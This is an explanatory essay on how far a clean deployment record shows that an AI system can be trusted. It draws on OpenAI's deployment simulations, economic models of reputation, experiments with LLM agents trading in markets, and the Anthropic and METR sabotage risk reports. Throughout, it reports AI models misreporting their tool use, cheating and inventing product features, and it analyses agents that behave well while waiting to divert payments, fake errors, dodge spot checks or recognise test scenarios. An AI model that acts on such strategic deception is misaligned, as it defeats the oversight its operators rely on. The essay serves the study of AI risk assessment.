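OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, which would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 for an actual rate of 10. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool use about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

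### How much the forecasts add

OpenAI's usual tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Among misbehaviours whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and pools three releases. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all of them right, and Challenging Prompts got two right.

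Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, all on extremism, where the test found no failures in any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. When smaller changes were included, the scores were closer, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16. The simulation also didn't require anyone to write a separate set of prompts for each category.

The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average. The rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. It was more accurate in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed less.

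A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only for those. It could act on large predicted changes instead, but the results there are less impressive. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them, including lying about tools. In the other three, which included fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the forecast predicted an improvement and the model got worse.

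The same data suggest that an assessor should be cautious about assuming that an update is "no worse". Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three updates, the rate went up in 14 of 27 comparisons. Some increases were tiny, and the conversations had changed too, but an assessor with this history would have struggled to justify 90% confidence that the next update wouldn't raise a given rate.

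### Changes in use and simulated tools

The forecasts could be wrong because people used the new model differently, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference between the replayed rates and the actual rates had to come mainly from the simulation. They measured the effect of the change in use by comparing GPT-5.4's responses to its own conversations with its responses to GPT-5.2's conversations.

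The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but have little control over what people will ask next month.

But use can also change within a release. In the earlier releases, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a release than they changed from one release to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during those periods, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the variation came from users. They now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

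Sessions that use tools are especially hard to replay. An agent's next step may depend on a file that has since changed, and an untested model could do real damage if it had access to live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services.

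They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used its coding agent, Codex. A separate model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also similar to its real ones. These were coding sessions inside one company with unusually complete records, so a customer who wanted to replay an agent's dealings with suppliers would probably have much less information.

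Because outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used the public conversations to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right about 64% of the time.

Public chat data were much less useful for predicting misbehaviour by agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contained at most two user messages. They argue that agents' failures increasingly depend on long tasks, background work and tools, which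 such conversations mostly lack.

### What carries over

Deployment simulation discards the old model's final response and keeps the situation that led to it, so it relies more on records of how people use AI systems than on records of how the old model behaved. Usage records may carry over to a new version better, because customers don't all change what they ask for as soon as a model is updated. But what a user has learned about how the old model behaves may lose its value, much as lenders' knowledge of a company seemed to when its chief executive changed.

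The bookkeeping firm can do the same on a small scale. It has 480 invoices with answers that an employee has checked, so it can run a new version on all of them before using it for real work. If the new version makes no mistakes, the firm can put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the version's failure rate for similar invoices, without assuming anything about the update. The firm can also test the new version on difficult contracts that the employee never gave to the old agent, since it still has the documents and her finished work.

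A replay is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure half as common as that would still happen about 250 times in 100 million messages. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rare but severe harms.

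New kinds of failure are even harder to catch, because somebody has to recognise them. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and they already knew about it when they ran the test. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of failure. They concluded that no new type occurred in more than about three in 100,000 responses, but they had to assume that the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in their sample of 700,000.

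The method also simulates only one response at a time, so it may miss problems that develop as a user and a new model react to each other. And old conversations contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. If the bookkeeping agent's next version can pay suppliers directly, replaying old invoices will test whether it reads the amounts correctly, but not whether it pays the same supplier twice.

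## When an untrustworthy system would have the same clean record

The bookkeeping firm has so far treated its agent's failures as mistakes, which occur at some rate whether or not anyone is checking. An agent might also do harm on purpose, such as by diverting a payment, and it could choose when. It might process thousands of invoices correctly while waiting for a better opportunity.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is a bad type, which diverts a payment on a random one in 10,000 tasks, and a 99% chance that it is a good type, which never does. By the same two-type calculation as before, 1,000 clean tasks lower the probability of the bad type only to about 0.91%. The firm would need about 23,000 clean tasks to lower it to 0.1%.

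The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record from a bad type divided by its probability from a good one. If both types behave equally well in ordinary use, the ratio is 1, and the firm should still put the probability at 1% after a million clean tasks. Economists call it pooling when good and bad types behave alike.

A clean record can even count slightly against a system. Suppose the good type makes an honest mistake on one task in 1,000, while the bad type takes extra care because it wants the firm to stop checking, and errs on only one in 10,000. Then 1,000 tasks without a mistake raise the probability that the system is the bad type from 1% to about 2.4%. Few firms would drop an accurate agent for this, but they shouldn't treat accuracy as a sign of good motives.

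If the bad type waits for opportunities, the firm should count opportunities instead of tasks. Suppose it misbehaves only when it handles a payment that nobody else will look at. If none of the 1,000 tasks involved such a payment, the clean record is no evidence about its motives. If 50 did, and the bad type would exploit one such opportunity in ten, a clean record lowers the probability that the agent is the bad type to about 0.005%. The firm could learn more from 50 staged opportunities than from 1,000 ordinary invoices, as long as the agent can't tell that they are staged. If it recognises nine in ten of them and behaves well when it does, 50 clean results lower the probability only to about 0.6%.

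### Why a bad type would behave well

Economists have worked out why a bad type might go to this trouble. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) consider an established company that faces a series of possible competitors, one market at a time. It can start a price war against any competitor that enters, but this costs it more than sharing the market. In the last market it has no reason to fight, because there are no later competitors to deter. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last market is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

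Kreps and Wilson then add a small probability that the company is a tough type that prefers to fight. An ordinary company now has a reason to fight early, because competitors will then continue to think it might be tough. If a competitor would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a price war, it will stay out as long as it puts the probability of toughness above (1/2)^n, where n is the number of markets left, including its own. If that probability starts at just 1%, competitors stay out until the last six markets, whether the series has 20 markets or 2,000, and until then nobody learns anything about the company's type.

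*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision-maker who relies on an adviser repeatedly, with more at stake on some occasions than on others. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy may give accurate advice for a while, even though this helps the decision-maker, because each accurate report makes the decision-maker more likely to believe the next. When enough is at stake, the enemy lies and gives up its credibility.

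Extending trust in stages limits the damage from an agent that makes mistakes, because the agent would also make them on small payments. But suppose the bookkeeping firm lets its agent make payments of up to $1,000 in the first year, and raises the limit to $100,000 if the record is clean. A bad type that could get away with only one false payment would gain a hundred times as much by waiting. It would therefore behave well throughout the first year, and the firm would raise the limit even though a good type would have had the same record.

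Waiting is also risky, because the firm might replace the agent before raising the limit, and a bad type would then gain nothing by having waited. With these figures, it would still wait if it had more than a 1% chance of lasting the year. If the limit rose only from $1,000 to $1,500, that chance would have to be more than two-thirds. A bad type therefore has less reason to hold back at a firm that replaces its agents often and extends their permissions only slightly at a time, so a clean record there is better evidence about motives.

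### How a good record becomes worth protecting

A long record can also improve behaviour. In *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, Diamond (1989) considers borrowers who have only safe projects, borrowers who have only risky ones, and borrowers who can choose. Lenders can't see which project a borrower has, but they can see who has defaulted.

Suppose a safe project turns a $100 loan into $130, while a risky one produces $150 half the time and nothing otherwise. Two-thirds of borrowers have only safe projects and a third have only risky ones, apart from a few who can choose. Lenders pay nothing for their money, need only to break even, and refuse anyone who has defaulted. The borrower who can choose then faces these terms:

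| Loan | Share of remaining borrowers with only risky projects | Amount owed | Expected profit, safe project | Expected profit, risky project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | $120.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Second | 20% | $111.11 | $18.89 | $19.44 |
| Third | 11% | $105.88 | $24.12 | $22.06 |

As defaulters drop out, lenders charge the remaining borrowers less. By the third loan, the safe project is more profitable even for a borrower who considers only the current loan. Diamond's borrowers also consider their future loans, all of which they would lose by defaulting and which are worth more once credit is cheap. A borrower with a long clean record may behave better than it did at the start because the record has become valuable.

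The improvement lasts only as long as the borrower expects to use its record. After ten repayments, a lender can't tell whether a borrower would always choose the safe project or is choosing it only to keep its credit cheap. The two types of borrower would behave differently on a loan they knew was their last.

### When a better reputation increases the temptation

A seller with a good reputation has a reason to protect it, because it brings future business. But customers also entrust more to that seller, so there is more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) combines both effects in one model and applies it mainly to AI agents that sell services through blockchain-based markets, where a cheated customer may not be able to trace an agent's account to anyone they could sue.

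The model has these parts:

- The level of the agent's reputation, which is how good its ratings are. Each period it moves part of the way towards the latest feedback.
- The maturity of its reputation, which is how much evidence stands behind the ratings, with recent evidence counting most.
- The business that customers entrust to the agent, v. It rises with level and maturity, and a high level attracts more business when the record is mature.
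- The fee, f, that an honest agent earns on each dollar of business. It also pays for the quality of its work, which affects its later ratings.
- The share of the business, θ, that the agent can take in a single betrayal. It then pays a restart cost and begins again with a poor reputation, for instance under a new identity.
- The weight, β, that the agent gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's.

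Gatta and colleagues get an explicit answer for the case in which reputation changes very slowly. The agent can then treat its current business as permanent, so staying honest is worth f × v in every period, or f × v / (1 − β) in total. It stays honest if

f × v / (1 − β) ≥ θ × v − restart cost + value of starting again

In their baseline, the fee is 6% and a betrayal captures 70% of the business. If the best possible reputation attracts $1 million of business per period, the restart cost is $50,000 and a new identity attracts $10,000. With β at 0.9, the two sides compare as follows.

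| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of betraying |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $120,000 | $95,400 |
| $446,000 | about $267,600 | about $267,600 |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $655,400 |

The agent is honest while its reputation is modest and cheats once it has an excellent one, because each extra dollar of business adds 60 cents to the value of honesty and 70 cents to the value of betrayal. In general, when reputation moves slowly and there is no deposit, temptation grows with reputation if θ is greater than f / (1 − β). If β is 0.95 instead, an extra dollar adds $1.20 to the value of honesty, and the agent stays honest at every level of business. A fairly small change in how much the agent cares about the future therefore determines whether a long record should reassure or worry a customer. When reputation changes faster, more reputation can raise temptation in some situations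 and lower it in others.

Gatta and colleagues also consider deposits that the agent loses if it cheats. Suppose the agent must deposit 10% of its business, and tying up the money costs it 3% of the deposit each period. At $1 million of business, honesty is now worth $570,000 and betrayal about $555,100, so the agent stays honest. But a deposit also makes honest work less profitable, and in the model an honest agent responds by providing the same quality or lower. As its ratings improve, its effort stays the same or falls, because it has less to gain from raising them further.

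The restart cost depends on how easily a cheat can get a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online communities where anyone could drop a bad reputation by registering again. Members can protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer until it has built up a record, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. In the example above, the agent with $1 million of business would stay honest without a deposit if starting again cost it about $105,400 or more. Gatta and colleagues add that an agent has even more reason to cheat if it can keep its old identity and part of its reputation afterwards. Their work is theoretical and includes no data on how real agents respond to these incentives.

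### AI agents that trade under reputation

Several experiments in 2026 put AI agents into markets with reputations. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 bought and sold an expert service. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. Sellers knew which problem a buyer had and could give the cheap treatment while charging for the expensive one. Four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds, and in some of the markets buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

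Sellers told to maximise their own profit cheated almost every time, whether or not buyers could recognise them. Their buyers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise sellers and 160 when they couldn't. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. Sellers with no stated objective cheated slightly less when buyers could recognise them, and their buyers earned 184 instead of 103. Telling sellers to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller had a much larger effect, removing most of the cheating.

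The sellers' behaviour fits the theory. Everyone knew which round was the last, so a selfish seller had no reason to be honest in that round or, by the reasoning about price wars, in any earlier one. The buyers did worse than the theory predicts. They had records of their own results but returned to sellers who had cheated them as long as the price was low, and a reputation can't keep sellers honest if buyers don't act on it.

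*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI merchants respond to a reputation penalty. The merchants wrote product listings and competed for sales. When competition was strong, they made up 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when instructed to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims, so it lowered a merchant's rating, which reduced its sales, when complaints rose above the level an honest seller would get by mistake.

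The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants made up. That changed only when the researchers also inserted a note after each fall in a merchant's rating, telling it to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. When the merchants kept the note in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without that memory, merchants became more honest after losing sales but went back to making things up once their ratings recovered.

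A buyer who observed one of these merchants during an honest spell might have mistaken the effect of the penalty for a lasting quality. Yang and colleagues tested fairly old models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, and newer ones may infer the consequences of a lower rating without being told. Reputation would then control their behaviour more effectively, but their good behaviour would be weaker evidence of how they would act if their ratings didn't matter.

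Reputation seemed to work somewhat better in *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), where 25 agents from five model families hired each other for real tasks, such as coding and data analysis, over 24 rounds. The buyer had to pay at least half of the agreed price, then decided how much of the rest to pay after inspecting the work. Agents could see how others had paid before, and those with better payment records tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.438.

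Liu and colleagues infer that the market gradually pushes bad payers aside. But the correlation could have other causes. Richer agents can more easily afford to pay in full, and some model families may be better at both earning money and judging work. The records were also noisy. Buyers underpaid for 14% of the adequate work they received, perhaps often because they couldn't judge it, so a supplier's payment history partly reflected its customers' mistakes.

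### Whose reputation is at stake

The economic models assume someone who profits from future business, remembers the past and would be harmed by losing a good reputation. That description fits the company behind an AI system better than the system itself.

| Assumption | The company behind the system | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| It gains from future business | Yes, through fees | Only if it has aims that continued use would serve |
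| It remembers its record | Yes | Often not between sessions, unless someone gives it a memory |
| It can start again under a new name | Yes, by renaming a product or opening a new account | Usually not, since the developer decides whether to retrain or replace it |
| It can keep what it takes | Yes | Only if it can act outside other people's control |

For most purposes, then, a customer can apply these models to the developer. A developer with many customers and years of expected revenue has much more to lose from a scandal than one that is about to close. The bookkeeping firm could ask its agent's developer for something like a deposit, such as a contract that makes the developer pay for any diverted money. This would give the developer a reason to investigate the agent's motives, though it wouldn't reveal them.

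A language model can produce a misleading record without remembering its past successes or planning a future betrayal. Training might leave it with a tendency to behave well in ordinary conversations but badly in some unusual situation, such as when it has unsupervised access to a large account. Its record would stay clean until that situation arose.

Unlike a single borrower or seller, one version of a model may have thousands of copies at work at once, and if one misbehaves openly, the developer can withdraw them all. A badly motivated model that misbehaved at random would therefore expose itself quickly. One that misbehaved only in rare situations where it was likely to succeed would run much less risk, and its copies might all recognise those situations without communicating, because they are the same model.

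### Deployment history in risk reports

AI developers have begun to report on whether their models might autonomously cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 in a pilot report, defining sabotage as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible.

Anthropic left most of the evidence from after Opus 4's release out of its report. It wanted the analysis to apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks, and a new model has no such evidence when it comes out. The company concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. It did rely on experience with earlier models, whose similarity to Opus 4 was one of its four main grounds for confidence. The others were Opus 4's limited capabilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous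 goals, and the company's monitoring and security.

The report also addresses the possibility that a bad model has been hiding. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. Anthropic therefore argues that the model's attempts at complicated sabotage would fail visibly often enough for someone to notice. The model could in theory have faked these errors, but earlier models had made similar errors and improved gradually, so models would have had to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable enough to fake the errors. Faking would also have been a strange strategy, because the errors led Anthropic to use the model less widely.

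If these arguments are right, an untrustworthy system with Opus 4's abilities probably couldn't have kept a clean record, so the record is good evidence that Opus 4 is not such a system. The arguments apply best to plans with many steps. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence is less reassuring about harm from a single action. If a firm checks a random 1% of an agent's work and the agent sabotages ten tasks, there is about a 90% chance that the checks will miss all ten.

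Anthropic tested whether Opus 4, when asked, could commit sabotage rarely enough to avoid spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. The model did extremely badly in the conditions Anthropic considered closest to real use. It did better when it could easily predict which cases would be monitored.

By 2026 Anthropic was making a similar argument from earlier experience for Claude Opus 4.6. Its report argued that the model was so close to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR had seen confidential information about the changes between the two models, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says they might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR considered this a minor issue and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

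METR also gave some weight to Opus 4.6's own record, saying it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". The lack of capability demonstrations may be the more informative part. METR had complained that Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities was a small survey of employees. If the model had been far more capable than those employees thought, some of its many users would probably have found out and said so. Public use can test what a model can do when people ask for its best work, but users seldom create the conditions in which a hidden motive would matter.

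Those conditions mostly occur outside ordinary customer use. The eight routes to catastrophe in the report on Opus 4.6 include sabotaging safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code and influencing decisions inside a major government. A few weeks of helping customers write emails and fix software would give a model few opportunities to do these things. In the terms used for the bookkeeping agent, the record covers the wrong mix of uses. METR thought the case for low risk should also depend on the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because a model might have better opportunities for sabotage in a company with weaker safeguards.

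### What a clean history counts against

A widely used model's record reveals more about some kinds of misbehaviour than others. The following table shows five separate calculations. In each, the probability that the system is bad starts at 1%, and users then record no misbehaviour in 10,000 tasks.

| How the bad system behaves | Chance of a clean record | Probability of a bad system afterwards |
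|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves on 1 task in 1,000, and users notice half | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| Misbehaves on 1 task in 10,000, and users always notice | 37% | 0.37% |
| Misbehaves on 1 task in 1,000, and users notice 1% | 90% | 0.91% |
| Misbehaves on 1 task in a million, and users always notice | 99% | 0.99% |
| Misbehaves only in a situation that has not yet occurred | 100% | 1% |

A clean record is strong evidence against frequent, careless misbehaviour. With enough use, it is also evidence against misbehaviour that is rare but random. Suppose customers give a model 100 million tasks and it misbehaves on one in 10,000. Even if they notice and report only one case in 1,000, the developer should expect about ten reports. The chance of receiving none is about one in 22,000. This is the best argument for taking public deployment seriously, but a single firm with 500 tasks can't make it from its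 own records. No amount of use provides evidence about the last row unless the relevant situation comes up.

Developers can also create situations in tests where a model might act on bad motives, and look for signs of those motives in its written reasoning, rather than wait for such situations to arise in deployment. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 included simulated scenarios, many of them newly generated for each run so that the model couldn't have learned them beforehand. METR still expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial. It was also unsure of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from these assessments, and it pointed to low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. The pilot report had already warned that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its methods.

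The model's written reasoning has similar limits. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that Opus 4 could plan complicated deception without writing some of it down. But the company didn't expect the text to reveal everything that influenced the model, and reported that some of the training had probably discouraged the model from writing down harmful thoughts. Anthropic said it had moved away from that kind of training in newer models so that it could rely more on their written reasoning.

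Another reply is that dangerous goals are unlikely to begin with because nothing in training rewards them. If so, it doesn't matter much that the record can't lower their probability further. METR broadly accepted this for Opus 4.6, but considered its clearly misaligned behaviour weak evidence that it had some bad goals. If, for example, a model with dangerous goals had a 70% chance of behaving this way and a merely careless model had a 50% chance, seeing the behaviour would raise a 1% probability of dangerous goals to only about 1.4%. METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would fit with dangerous goals, and this calculation requires some such estimate.

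During 2026, AI agents from more than one developer took serious actions that nobody had authorised, so AI agents as a whole no longer have a clean record to argue from. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though its models had been in public use for several months longer than when METR wrote its review. A longer record is consistent with a higher risk estimate because a few more months of ordinary use hardly change the probability of misbehaviour that depends on unusual conditions. Each new model may also be better at recognising those conditions than the models that built up the record.
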